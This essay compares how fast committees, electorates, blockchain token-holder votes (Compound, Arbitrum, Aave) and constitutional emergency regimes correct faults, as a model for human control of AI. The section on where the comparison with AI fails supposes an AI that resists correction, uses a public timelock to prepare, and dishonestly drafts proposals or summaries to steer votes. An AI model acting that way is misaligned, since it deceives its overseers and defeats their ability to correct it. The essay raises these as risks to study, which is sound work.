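| Who had to decide | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* | The ship hits a rock, 13 January 2012 | Order to abandon ship, the same evening | Just over an hour |
| UN Security Council | Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Resolution 660 demands withdrawal, 2 August 1990 | Less than a day |
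| Federal Reserve committee | Powell's statement, 28 February 2020 | Rate cut announced, 3 March 2020 | 4 days |
| Federal Reserve committee | First conference call, 9 January 2008 | Rate cut announced, 22 January 2008 | 13 days |
| US Congress | Treasury and Federal Reserve heads ask its leaders for a bank rescue, 18 September 2008 | Rescue becomes law, 3 October 2008 | 15 days |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | It learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | International emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
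| UK voters | Prime minister promises a referendum on EU membership, 23 January 2013 | Vote to leave, 23 June 2016 | 3 years and 5 months |
| UN Security Council | Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Russia vetoes a demand for withdrawal, 25 February 2022 | No order |

The captain, Francesco Schettino, gave his order sooner than most of the groups in the table, but his was the most clearly late. He had full authority and was on the bridge when the ship struck. His crew soon told him that several compartments were flooding, yet he waited more than an hour to order everyone to abandon ship. By then the ship was listing, which made some of the lifeboats hard or impossible to launch, and 32 people died. An individual can decide without a quorum, but if he hesitates, there may be no one who can outvote him.

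The Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a permanent veto. In 1990 it took less than a day to order Iraq out of Kuwait, because none of the five objected. In 2022 eleven members voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia, one of the five, vetoed the resolution. A committee in charge of an AI would have the same difficulty if the department that profits from the AI held a veto. Even the 1990 order was not enough by itself, since Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an international coalition drove it out in February 1991.

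The House rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply the same day. The Senate passed an amended version two days later, and the House accepted it on 3 October. This reversal looks like the crisis effect in the study by Alesina and colleagues, though changes to the bill also won votes. The law let the Treasury spend up to 700 billion dollars on troubled assets and make most of the decisions about how to spend it. Congress came closer to handing the problem to an executive than to giving a specific command.

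The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared the emergency that day, 30 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak. The declaration came with recommendations, which governments were free to ignore.

The British referendum was not binding, either. Voters could choose whether to leave the EU, but not what should replace membership. The government needed an Act of Parliament before it could give formal notice in March 2017, and the country did not leave until January 2020. But referendums need not take years. On 27 June 2015 the Greek prime minister called one on the terms set by Greece's creditors, and the country voted on 5 July. About 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms, but the ballot offered no alternative to them, and eight days later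 the government accepted a new bailout with strict conditions.

### What these cases can show

These cases show that a committee of central bankers can give a specific order within days, that a council of 15 countries can do so within hours, and that an individual can be too slow even when he is present and in charge. They can't show how much slower the average assembly is than the average committee, because they involved different kinds of questions. Evacuating a ship is more urgent than leaving the EU was, so the difference in speed may be due to the question rather than to who was deciding.

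In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) had similarly complained that scholars in his field liked to compare Britain with the United States, although the two differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference matters. He recommended studying many countries, preferably all the relevant ones, and cited Barbara Geddes's work on how choosing cases by their outcome can bias the answer.

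That bias is a serious risk here, because decisions that were eventually made are the easiest to time. The Ukraine veto is in the table only because there was a formal vote to record. If a committee never put a fault on its agenda, or a population never started a petition, there may be no date from which to count. A list of completed decisions therefore probably makes both groups and individuals look faster than they are. Individuals' failures to act often leave even fewer records, because individuals hold no meetings and take no minutes.

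The times also depend heavily on when the count begins. The 15 days for Congress become 18 if the count begins with the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008, and about 14 months if it begins with the first serious trouble in the credit markets in August 2007. The Federal Reserve's 4 days in 2020 become 33 if the count begins with the WHO's declaration. Bernanke told the committee on 9 January 2008 that he had become "increasingly concerned" about the interest rate, so at least one member had recognised the problem before the 13 days began.

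## Software that is corrected by vote

Decisions made on a blockchain are easier to time. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of, and it can hold programs as well as payments. Every computer on the network runs these programs the same way, so no operator can switch one off or quietly edit it. Many of the programs change only when the people who hold a particular digital token vote for the change, usually with one vote per token. The ledger records when each vote took place and keeps both failed and successful proposals.

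A proposal normally contains the exact change to make. If it passes, anyone can put it into effect, often after a fixed waiting period called a timelock. The proposal is a specific command that the program does not have to interpret and cannot reject. Of the five steps in a correction, the program always completes the last, carrying out the order, so any failure must lie in noticing the fault, deciding to act, wording the order or delivering it. These are about the closest historical cases to a perfectly obedient AI with a population principal.

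Voting power depends on tokens held, though, so someone with 100,000 tokens outvotes 10,000 people with one token each. Many holders also delegate their votes to people who follow the subject closely. The voters resemble shareholders more than a national electorate, and they can probably decide faster than an electorate could.

### Nine days at Compound

Compound is a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. People deposit digital currencies for others to borrow, and both lenders and borrowers earn a token called COMP. Holders of COMP vote on changes to the program. In September 2021, they approved Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to none. It let them split the COMP rewards unequally between lenders and borrowers, and it took effect on 29 September.

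The new code contained a mistake that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. By the time The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021), a few hours after the update, users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth some 50 million dollars. Robert Leshner, who founded the company that originally developed Compound, said the loss could not exceed 280,000 COMP because most of the reserve sat in a separate contract (a program on a blockchain). But nobody could pause the payouts, and any change to the program had to go through a seven-day process.

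The week was split into roughly two days for reading a proposal, three for voting and two for the timelock. The company had given up control on purpose. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the process was meant to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through and to stop the company from being the main decision-maker.

Within hours of the discovery, a member of the community submitted Proposal 63, which would have turned off the rewards until somebody wrote a proper repair. It won the vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221 (Compound, 2021), but its author cancelled it on 6 October. The stop would have made transactions fail at several other services that automatically claimed COMP for their users.

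While holders were dealing with Proposal 63, more of the reserve became exposed. Changing the program took a vote and a week's wait, but anyone could add to the damage with a single transaction by calling a function that topped up the faulty contract from the reserve. Nobody had called it for about two months, so when somebody did on 3 October, it released a backlog of roughly 202,000 COMP. That pushed the amount exposed past the upper limit Leshner had given less than four days earlier.

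Proposal 64 passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and repaired the bug without breaking the other services. Compound dates the repair to Friday 8 October, and Blockworks dates it to Saturday the 9th. Compound's own record is the better authority, and a change late on Friday evening in San Francisco would fit both dates. By Compound's date, the working correction took nine days.

By Compound's count on 14 October, users had returned 163,000 of the COMP they had wrongly claimed and still held about 200,000, worth some $60 million. Another 130,000 could have been wrongly claimed but was not. The total, about 493,000 COMP, was far more than the first evening's limit of 280,000. The program could not take back what it had paid out, so recovery depended on users choosing to return it. Proposal 65, on which holders were still voting that week, would restore normal claims and list what each user owed,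 though only for the record.

A faster public response would have saved some of this money. Users claimed 168,000 COMP within a few hours of the update, before most committees could have met, but they claimed nearly 200,000 more after the first evening.

The votes also complicate the argument that a stop order needs less agreement than a steering order. At Compound, the stop order drew 162,221 votes against it, and the repair drew none. As with the town's buses, much depends on what happens after the stop, and other people had built services that relied on Compound's payouts continuing. The long process gave the author of Proposal 63 time to see this and withdraw it, but Proposal 62 had been through the same process without any voter objecting.

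### A council that can act without a vote

Arbitrum One is a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and settles them on Ethereum. Its token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which decides by voting on a blockchain. They also elect a 12-member Security Council, which can change the network's core programs immediately if nine members sign.

The council used this power after a theft on 18 April 2026 from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents deposited ether. A program that moves rsETH between blockchains released 116,500 tokens, worth about 292 million dollars, although nobody had given up the matching tokens on the other blockchain. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* reports that within 46 minutes the thief had borrowed about 236 million dollars from three lending programs, Aave, Compound and Euler, using stolen tokens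 as security. KelpDAO paused its contracts at 18:21 UTC. Part of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about 71 million dollars, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

Only the thief had the key to that address, so the council altered the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the altered contract could send an instruction as if it came from the thief's address. The council used it to move the ether to a holding address and then restored the original contract, all in one step.

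Griff Green, a member of the council, said that the members had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the freeze. According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), nine of the 12 members backed it. The freeze required nine votes, so it would have failed with one fewer.

The council froze the ETH at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The council's notice gives the same time on 21 April, but that date must be a slip, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day. The freeze came 57 hours after Kelp's pause, at 3:26 a.m. UTC on 21 April, which may be why other accounts date it to the 21st.

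The council's freeze took more than two days, and it worked only because the thief had not yet moved the ether. Commenters under the notice still praised the council's speed, and one wrote that it had frozen the funds "within hours". Another suggested that if the freeze had taken days, Arbitrum should review its monitoring or the number of signatures it requires.

A council that slow would still have helped Compound. Stopping the payouts 57 hours after the first evening's reports would have ended them on 2 October, too late for the first 168,000 COMP but a day before the backlog of 202,000 reached the faulty contract.

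### Releasing the money

The council let the token holders decide what to do with the frozen ether. On 25 April, Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), written with KelpDAO and others, proposed giving it to an effort to compensate holders of rsETH. The timetable was about 49 days: two weeks for discussion and a non-binding poll, three days before voting opened, two weeks of voting, and 18 days of waiting periods after the vote.

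Several delegates wanted to go faster, including a council member who stressed that he was speaking only as a delegate. But they had to agree on a plan, where the council had needed only a yes or no, and this raised questions that the freeze had not. They asked whether Arbitrum's own users should come first if the money did not cover every loss, or whether everyone should take the same cut. They also asked who would check that the money reached the victims.

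The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports 90.96 per cent support in the poll. By then, however, a law firm had served a restraining notice on the DAO, on 1 May, on behalf of people who held unpaid court judgments against North Korea. According to The Defiant, the firm argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, so the ether was North Korean property and could go towards the judgments.

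According to Aave Labs, its American company, Aave LLC, then asked a New York court to lift the notice. On 8 May the judge allowed the DAO to vote on transferring the ether to Aave LLC, provided that the restraint moved with it. The holders therefore voted on an amended order, published on 11 May, under which Aave LLC would receive the ether but could not spend it without the court's permission. The remaining steps take about 35 days, so the transfer could not happen before the middle of June, eight weeks after the freeze. The transfer would change only who held the ether, because the court still had to decide whether the victims could have it.

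The program that held the ether would have carried out a valid vote whatever the court had ordered, because nothing in its code referred to courts. The notice had force because the voters and the companies involved did not want to defy a judge. An AI that recognised only its principal's signature would also ignore court orders, so people would have to settle any conflict between a court and an electorate.

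The delegates took great care over the wording. In the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, one of them noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ether less than the text stated. The difference, worth about a hundred dollars, was to cover the network's fee.

Other money made the wait less harmful. A relief fund had raised more than 300 million dollars by 30 April, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), and Aave Labs expected the recovery effort to borrow replacement funds while the court considered the case.

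The council froze funds again in the autumn, after hackers robbed the exchange Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) dates this freeze to 29 October and Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) to 30 October. Binance asked for the money on 5 November, and the vote was due to close on 4 December. A wait of at least 18 days would follow, so Binance could not receive anything before 22 December, more than seven weeks after the freeze.

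### Was Aave too slow?

Commenting on the April freeze, Robby Greenfield compared Arbitrum's council with Aave, which token holders also govern. He wrote that Aave's governance, designed for deliberation, could not adjust its settings before the damage spread.

Aave's own records support only part of this. Aave has a Guardian, a body that can freeze a market without a vote by token holders. *rsETH incident* (2026), a notice posted on Aave's forum the same day, shows that the Guardian began freezing the rsETH markets at 18:52 UTC, 31 minutes after Kelp's pause.

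*rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) finds that the thief deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave and borrowed about 193 million dollars against it. According to Glassnode, the thief had finished borrowing before Kelp's pause, so even one person who could act immediately would have been too late, unless they had noticed the theft before Kelp acted on it.

The Guardian was slower to respond to the next problem. Depositors hurried to withdraw their ether, and the amount available on Aave's main market fell from 689 million dollars at 17:00 to 1.5 million by 19:00. The Guardian froze that market at 2:28 the next morning, about seven hours after the money had run out. A commenter on Aave's forum, replying under *rsETH incident*, complained that the Guardians "operate on human timelines" and called for software agents that could freeze markets by themselves.

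Greenfield's criticism fits a later step better. To recover the thief's collateral, Aave's token holders approved a plan to temporarily change the price the program used for rsETH. ForkLog reports that this made the program treat the thief's loans as under-secured and liquidate them, which happened on 6 May. Somebody cancelled and resubmitted the proposal along the way, and a user commenting on *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* called the process "extremely slow".

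| Action | Who decided | Time after Kelp's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze Aave's rsETH markets | Guardian | 31 minutes |
| Freeze Aave's main ether market | Guardian | 8 hours |
| Freeze the thief's ether on Arbitrum | Security Council | 57 hours |
| Liquidate the thief's loans on Aave | Aave's token holders | 18 days |
| Hand the frozen ether to Aave LLC | Arbitrum's token holders | 8 weeks at the earliest |

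All five decisions concern the same theft, which makes them easier to compare. The committees took between half an hour and a little over two days, while the populations took weeks. But the committees gave stop orders and the populations gave steering orders, so the table cannot show how much of the difference came from the number of people deciding. At Compound, the same population voted on both kinds of order, and the stop order was no quicker, because both had to go through the same seven-day process.

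### Delays that help and shortcuts that hurt

A delay saved most of the money in an earlier theft. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, raised about $150 million worth of ether in 2016. On 17 June that year, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and began moving out about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The attacker could only move the ether into a subsidiary fund with the same rules, which prevented any withdrawal for at least 27 days and then required a further proposal period.

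Ethereum's developers and users argued for most of that time. They first planned to change the network's software to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped this plan in late June after researchers found it would expose the network to attacks. They then considered rewriting the ledger so investors could get their ether back. An informal poll of ether holders favoured this, and most of the people running the network adopted the new software on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. A minority refused on principle and kept using the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

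In both this case and Compound's, people found a serious flaw in the first order in time to withdraw it. The delay at The DAO lengthened $W$, the time until the harm was irreversible, because it held back the attacker. Compound's delay instead held back the voters, so it lengthened $T$, the time the correction took, and users could meanwhile claim whatever the faulty contract held.

Shortening $T$ can be dangerous too. Beanstalk, another financial program on Ethereum, had a fast voting route for emergencies. In April 2022 an attacker briefly borrowed enough voting power to pass an emergency proposal that handed over the program's funds. The vote was valid under Beanstalk's rules, so the program carried out the proposal. Arbitrum's council is also a fast route, but an attacker cannot get its members' signatures by borrowing tokens. Its weakness is that nine people can alter the core of a network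 that holds billions of dollars, and several commenters asked the council to publish rules for when it may use this power.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

These programs do not plan, so Compound's code did nothing to resist repair during the nine days it contained a fault. The people who gained from the fault could read the forum and respond to a proposed repair, and they could see on the ledger when it could take effect. An AI that resisted correction would have the same information, and a public timelock would give it days to prepare. The Compound case is therefore an optimistic guide to how well a slow public could correct such an AI.

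These programs also don't persuade anyone. The voters who approved Proposal 62 were mistaken, but the program had not misled them. An AI, however, might draft the proposals, summarise the arguments for busy delegates or answer their questions about its own faults. If it did any of this dishonestly, it could get the order it wanted through a vote that looked normal on the ledger.

The third difference may favour AI. Compound's program paid out 168,000 COMP in an evening because its code required it. An AI asked to divide rewards between lenders and borrowers might have noticed that nobody could have intended this, and held the payments until someone confirmed them. It could also have acted on a plain instruction such as "stop paying people more than they have earned", without waiting for anyone to write and test a patch. But it would have had to work out how much each person had earned, and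 the voters could not have checked in advance how it would interpret the instruction, the way they could check code.

Checking did not always work even with code, since Proposal 62 passed with no votes against it. Checking a correction that retrains an AI would be harder still. A delegate can spot a discrepancy of 0.05 ether in a transaction, but nobody can yet read through the billions of numbers that make up a large language model and confirm that a change to them carries out the order.

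## Emergency powers in constitutions

Token holders gave Arbitrum's council its power to act alone before any theft had occurred. States have long made similar arrangements, in which a public that can't give orders quickly authorises someone in advance to give them on its behalf during a crisis. About 90 per cent of constitutions now have rules for a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), and at least 125 governments declared one because of COVID-19.

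An official with emergency powers can issue a specific command within hours, without waiting for the public to meet, draft one and vote on it. But the official may misuse the powers or refuse to give them up, and then the public has to correct the official as well as the AI.

### The parts of an emergency rule

Suppose the town below the sorcerer's hill adopts this rule: "If the miller reports that the stream has passed the red mark, the mayor may give orders to any broom for three days, unless the council ends the emergency sooner." The miller declares the emergency, and the mayor may then command brooms but may not raise taxes or lock up the council.

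A small change to any part can make the other limits ineffective. If the mayor reads the mark himself, he can give himself the power. If the power lasts "until the danger is over", the mayor will probably decide when that is. If he can renew the three days, they hardly limit him. If he can dismiss the council, nobody is left to end the emergency early.

Bjørnskov and Voigt, two economists, ask two further questions about each constitution: which events justify a declaration, and who checks that the measures are legal. Their figures show how the rules have changed:

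| Share of constitutions or countries surveyed | Earlier | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| Emergency has a set period, and the legislature must agree to extend it | Just under 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |
| Government may suspend some rights | 70% (1950) | 69% |

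One person can now declare an emergency in most of these countries. More of them limit the length of an emergency than did in 1979, but nearly two thirds still don't require both a set period and a vote to extend it.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls as its chief magistrates, and either could block the other. In an emergency a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator who outranked both consuls. The dictator had a particular task, such as fighting a war, and held office for at most six months. He could not extend his own term, and he depended on the Senate for money.

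A Roman consul who named a dictator gave himself a superior, so he had little reason to declare an emergency lightly. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a consul's trapped army and resigned the dictatorship on the sixteenth day. The details are probably legend, but Romans repeated the story as a model of how a dictator should behave.

The rule that only a consul could name a dictator also had a gap. In 217 BC Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed one of the consuls, and the Romans could not easily get word to the other, so the people elected Fabius Maximus to serve as dictator.

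The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Their wars had moved overseas and lasted for years, so a six-month command was too short to be much use, and the Senate extended the terms of ordinary commanders instead. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, when he captured Rome with his own army and obtained a law making him dictator for no fixed term. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

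A time limit on emergency powers needs someone able to enforce it when it expires. Roman dictators before Sulla and Caesar stepped down on time, probably because the Senate and rival aristocrats were strong enough to make staying on dangerous. Sulla and Caesar kept the title but dropped the time limit, and nobody could hold them to the old rule because they commanded the armies.

### Hamilton's case for one person

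Alexander Hamilton cited the Roman dictatorship in *Federalist No. 70* (1788), one of the essays he and two others wrote to win support for the US Constitution. He pointed out that even Rome, a republic wary of kings, had often had to take refuge in the power of a single man. He used this to defend a permanent office, the presidency, against people who wanted several executives or a council that shared in the president's decisions.

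His argument has two parts, and the first is about speed. A single person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and these qualities diminish as more people share the power. Two executives of equal rank will sometimes disagree, and in a war their disagreement could paralyse the government or split the country into factions. But Hamilton thought that quick decisions in a legislature did more harm than good, because argument among many members helps to check a majority's excesses.

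The other part of Hamilton's argument is about blame. If several people make a decision, each can blame the others, and the public may never learn who was responsible. A group, he wrote, tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". People can more easily watch a single president and vote him out.

Hamilton gave examples to support the claim about speed but no measurements. In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups needed no more information than individuals before deciding, though they probably took more time. The argument about blame matters more to a public that wants to remain the principal, because it explains how delegation might make correction easier. But that argument holds only if people can see what the official has done and can remove him in time. Hamilton's president faced an election every four years. Secrecy, one of the four qualities Hamilton praised, also makes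 faults harder to notice.

### Two models of emergency power

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes a neo-Roman model of emergency powers from a legislative one. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution itself provides for a temporary regime in which the executive takes over powers that normally belong to others. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary law that gives the executive special powers. Parliament then monitors how the executive uses them, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend them. According to the paper, long-established democracies have come to rely mostly on the legislative model.

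Modern versions of the neo-Roman model often omit the Roman safeguard that one person declares the emergency and another acts. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president consults other officials but both declares the emergency and exercises the powers himself. Charles de Gaulle invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four generals had seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September.

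Emergency powers under the legislative model can also last too long. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament took eight days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Independent reviewers reported on how the government used these powers, but Parliament, which was supposed to end them, kept renewing or re-enacting the Act for a quarter of a century. It then replaced the Act with a permanent law.

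### Larger majorities for each renewal

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes emergency powers that become harder to renew over time. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared that each new attack would bring another round of repressive laws. In his design, the president may act alone for only a week or two while the legislature considers the matter. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for about two months. Under what he called a "supermajoritarian escalator", each further two-month period needs a larger majority, up to 80 per cent.

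In a legislature of 100 members who all vote, the escalator works like this:

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end the emergency by voting no |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

The opponents do not have to agree on anything else. They may think that the emergency is over, that the government has handled it badly or that it was never real. They don't have to propose a replacement policy either. A slow or divided legislature is usually bad at issuing orders, but here, if it fails to vote, the emergency powers lapse and the normal institutions regain their authority. An AI would be following the same rule if it asked its principal a question and stopped when it got no answer.

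South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A declaration of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, later ones need 60 per cent, and each can last at most three months.

But a long emergency may be real. If an invasion lasted a year, 21 members could end the government's war powers or demand something unrelated in return for their votes, which would make them a veto player over the emergency in Tsebelis's sense. The escalator would also never constrain a government whose party holds 85 seats, and such a government may be the one that most needs restraining.

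Other scholars doubted that the plan could work. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed creating a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that if legislators are too frightened or too partisan to restrain a president in a crisis, as Ackerman argued, they are unlikely to adopt his rule or to uphold it when it matters. The objection is weaker if a country adopts the rule in calm times, as South Africa did in its new constitution. But a frightened legislature can still get around the rule by passing permanent laws, which need only an ordinary majority.

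### What the cross-country evidence shows

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index that runs from 0 (the tightest limits on an emergency government) to 1 (no limits). Half of it measures how easily a government can declare an emergency. The other half measures the powers the government gains by doing so, such as suspending rights or censoring the press. They scored up to 351 past and present constitutions. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 at independence in 1957 to 0.51 under its 1969 constitution, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies had the same average score, 0.31.

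These scores describe the written rules. To measure the rules' effects, researchers have to separate them from the effects of the crisis, since a country under emergency rule has usually just had a war, a coup attempt or an earthquake.

In an earlier study, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. Controlling for severity removes much of the disaster's own effect, but countries whose constitutions grant more emergency powers may also have worse hospitals and building codes, which could explain part of the difference in deaths.

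In a comparison of some 850 emergencies, many countries soon regained their earlier civil liberties, but recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power. Every country compared had been through an emergency, so the difference can't simply be due to some having had a crisis and others not. It could still be due to worse crises in the countries with stronger executives.

The pandemic was closer to a fair test, because governments faced the same disease at about the same time, though its severity varied. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom. Many also governed by executive decree instead of declaring an emergency, which let them avoid the rules that come with a declaration.

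In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) examined which governments broke their own emergency rules during the pandemic. In earlier work on 853 declarations, they had judged 115 unlawful, about one in seven, and found that autocracies were more likely to break the rules. During the pandemic, however, democracies were more likely to break them, as were countries with a stronger rule of law and those with more permissive emergency provisions. Good courts and an elected government evidently did not ensure that officials stayed within the powers the public had given them.

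### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best-known estimate of the political risk of emergency powers comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion in an ordinary year were 4 per cent, for example, it would be 7 per cent in a year of emergency rule.

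The same figures could appear even if emergency powers did no harm, for example if serious crises by themselves raised the chance of erosion from 4 to 7 per cent and governments declared emergencies only during such crises. Controlling for wars and recessions helps, but leaders who already mean to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare emergencies, and their intentions are hard to measure. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge something like this in an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), which calls emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy that may also speed its decline. That version put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries over the same years, so the size of the estimated effect depends on choices in the analysis.

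*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* discusses Turkey, where it is hard to separate the effects of emergency rule from those of other causes. The government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it for two years. During that time it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and held a referendum that gave the president much wider powers. Emergency rule made the dismissals easier, but Turkey's democracy had been weakening for years, and a government that had just survived a coup might have purged its opponents anyway.

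A crisis can also harm democracy without the use of emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might harm democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two cause the main damage. If that is right, some of the 75 per cent is due to the crisis itself.

Studies can also understate the effect of emergency powers by missing undeclared ones. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government has issued so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counted India as free of emergency rule in those years would make this error. Overall, the evidence supports a warning that emergencies and democratic decline occur together, but it does not show how much of the decline a better-designed rule would prevent.

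### American emergencies that do not end

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, congressional investigators discovered in the 1970s that emergency rule in the United States had already lasted over four decades. The journalist Becky Little writes that four emergencies were still in force, the oldest a bank emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to keep this from happening again.

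Under the Act, the president declares an emergency and exercises the powers that the declaration makes available. The Brennan Center (2019), a legal institute at New York University, counted 136 such powers in federal law. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 of them require only the declaration.

Each emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the preceding 90 days. Doing nothing ends the emergency, but the president is the one who renews it, and a notice takes little effort. One notice reproduced by the Federal Register (2026) renewed emergencies declared or expanded in five separate orders. The emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 2001 entered its 26th year in September 2026, after a 25th renewal, this one by Donald Trump, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National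 Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property.

The limit once took effect by accident. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018. The previous renewal had come early, in January 2017, and the president made the next one as usual in March 2018.

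The number of national emergencies in force in the United States has grown. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported 30 in force in February 2019 and another 21 that had ended. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later found 48 in force, and other counts come to about 50. Most are the legal basis for economic sanctions against foreign governments or groups, which many members of Congress support and do not want to end. The total therefore exaggerates how much of American life depends on emergency powers, but it shows that a declaration no longer marks a short period of crisis.

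Congress was supposed to be the other limit, and the Act originally let a majority of both chambers end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. If every senator votes, 34 of the 100 can sustain a veto and keep an emergency in force, whereas 21 could end one under the last step of Ackerman's escalator.

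The difference decided the outcome in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two thirds. Under the Act's original wording, the first two votes would have ended the emergency in March 2019. Instead it lasted until January 2021, when Joe Biden took office and cancelled it. The crisis, the president and the votes are the same under both versions of the Act, so the rule alone accounts for the extra 22 months.

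POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a group that monitors the US government, counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended since 1976. That was the COVID-19 emergency, which ended in April 2023 when Biden signed a congressional resolution, a month before he had planned to end it himself. The president's veto is one reason Congress has ended so few emergencies. Another is that members have mostly ignored the Act's requirement that each chamber consider every six months whether an emergency should continue, though a discussion would do them no harm.

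Courts are more willing to limit how presidents use emergency powers than to question whether an emergency exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had imposed by declaring a trade emergency the previous April, but the emergency itself remained in effect. The next month he told Congress that it would continue for another year (message reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026).

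### How long the need lasts

The argument for such powers is that a legislature can't foresee every disaster or meet quickly enough to deal with one. Senator Gary Peters, who opened a U.S. Senate hearing on the Act, said that Congress had given presidents broad powers so that they could act quickly when disaster struck, and that most of those powers had never been used. Diamond agrees that earlier presidents mostly kept their emergency powers, apart from the economic ones, for real crises. Another argument is that leaders will do whatever they think necessary in a crisis, so it is better to write limits in advance. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* distinguishes legalists, who want constitutions to constrain emergency powers, from extralegalists, who think the gravest crises call for action outside the law.

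Custom restrains leaders only as long as they follow it. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many non-economic emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any other recent president did in four or eight years. The count doesn't show whether each order was justified. But Diamond's main example, an energy emergency declared on Trump's first day back in office, is hard to reconcile with the fact that his administration was trying to block new wind farms in the same period.

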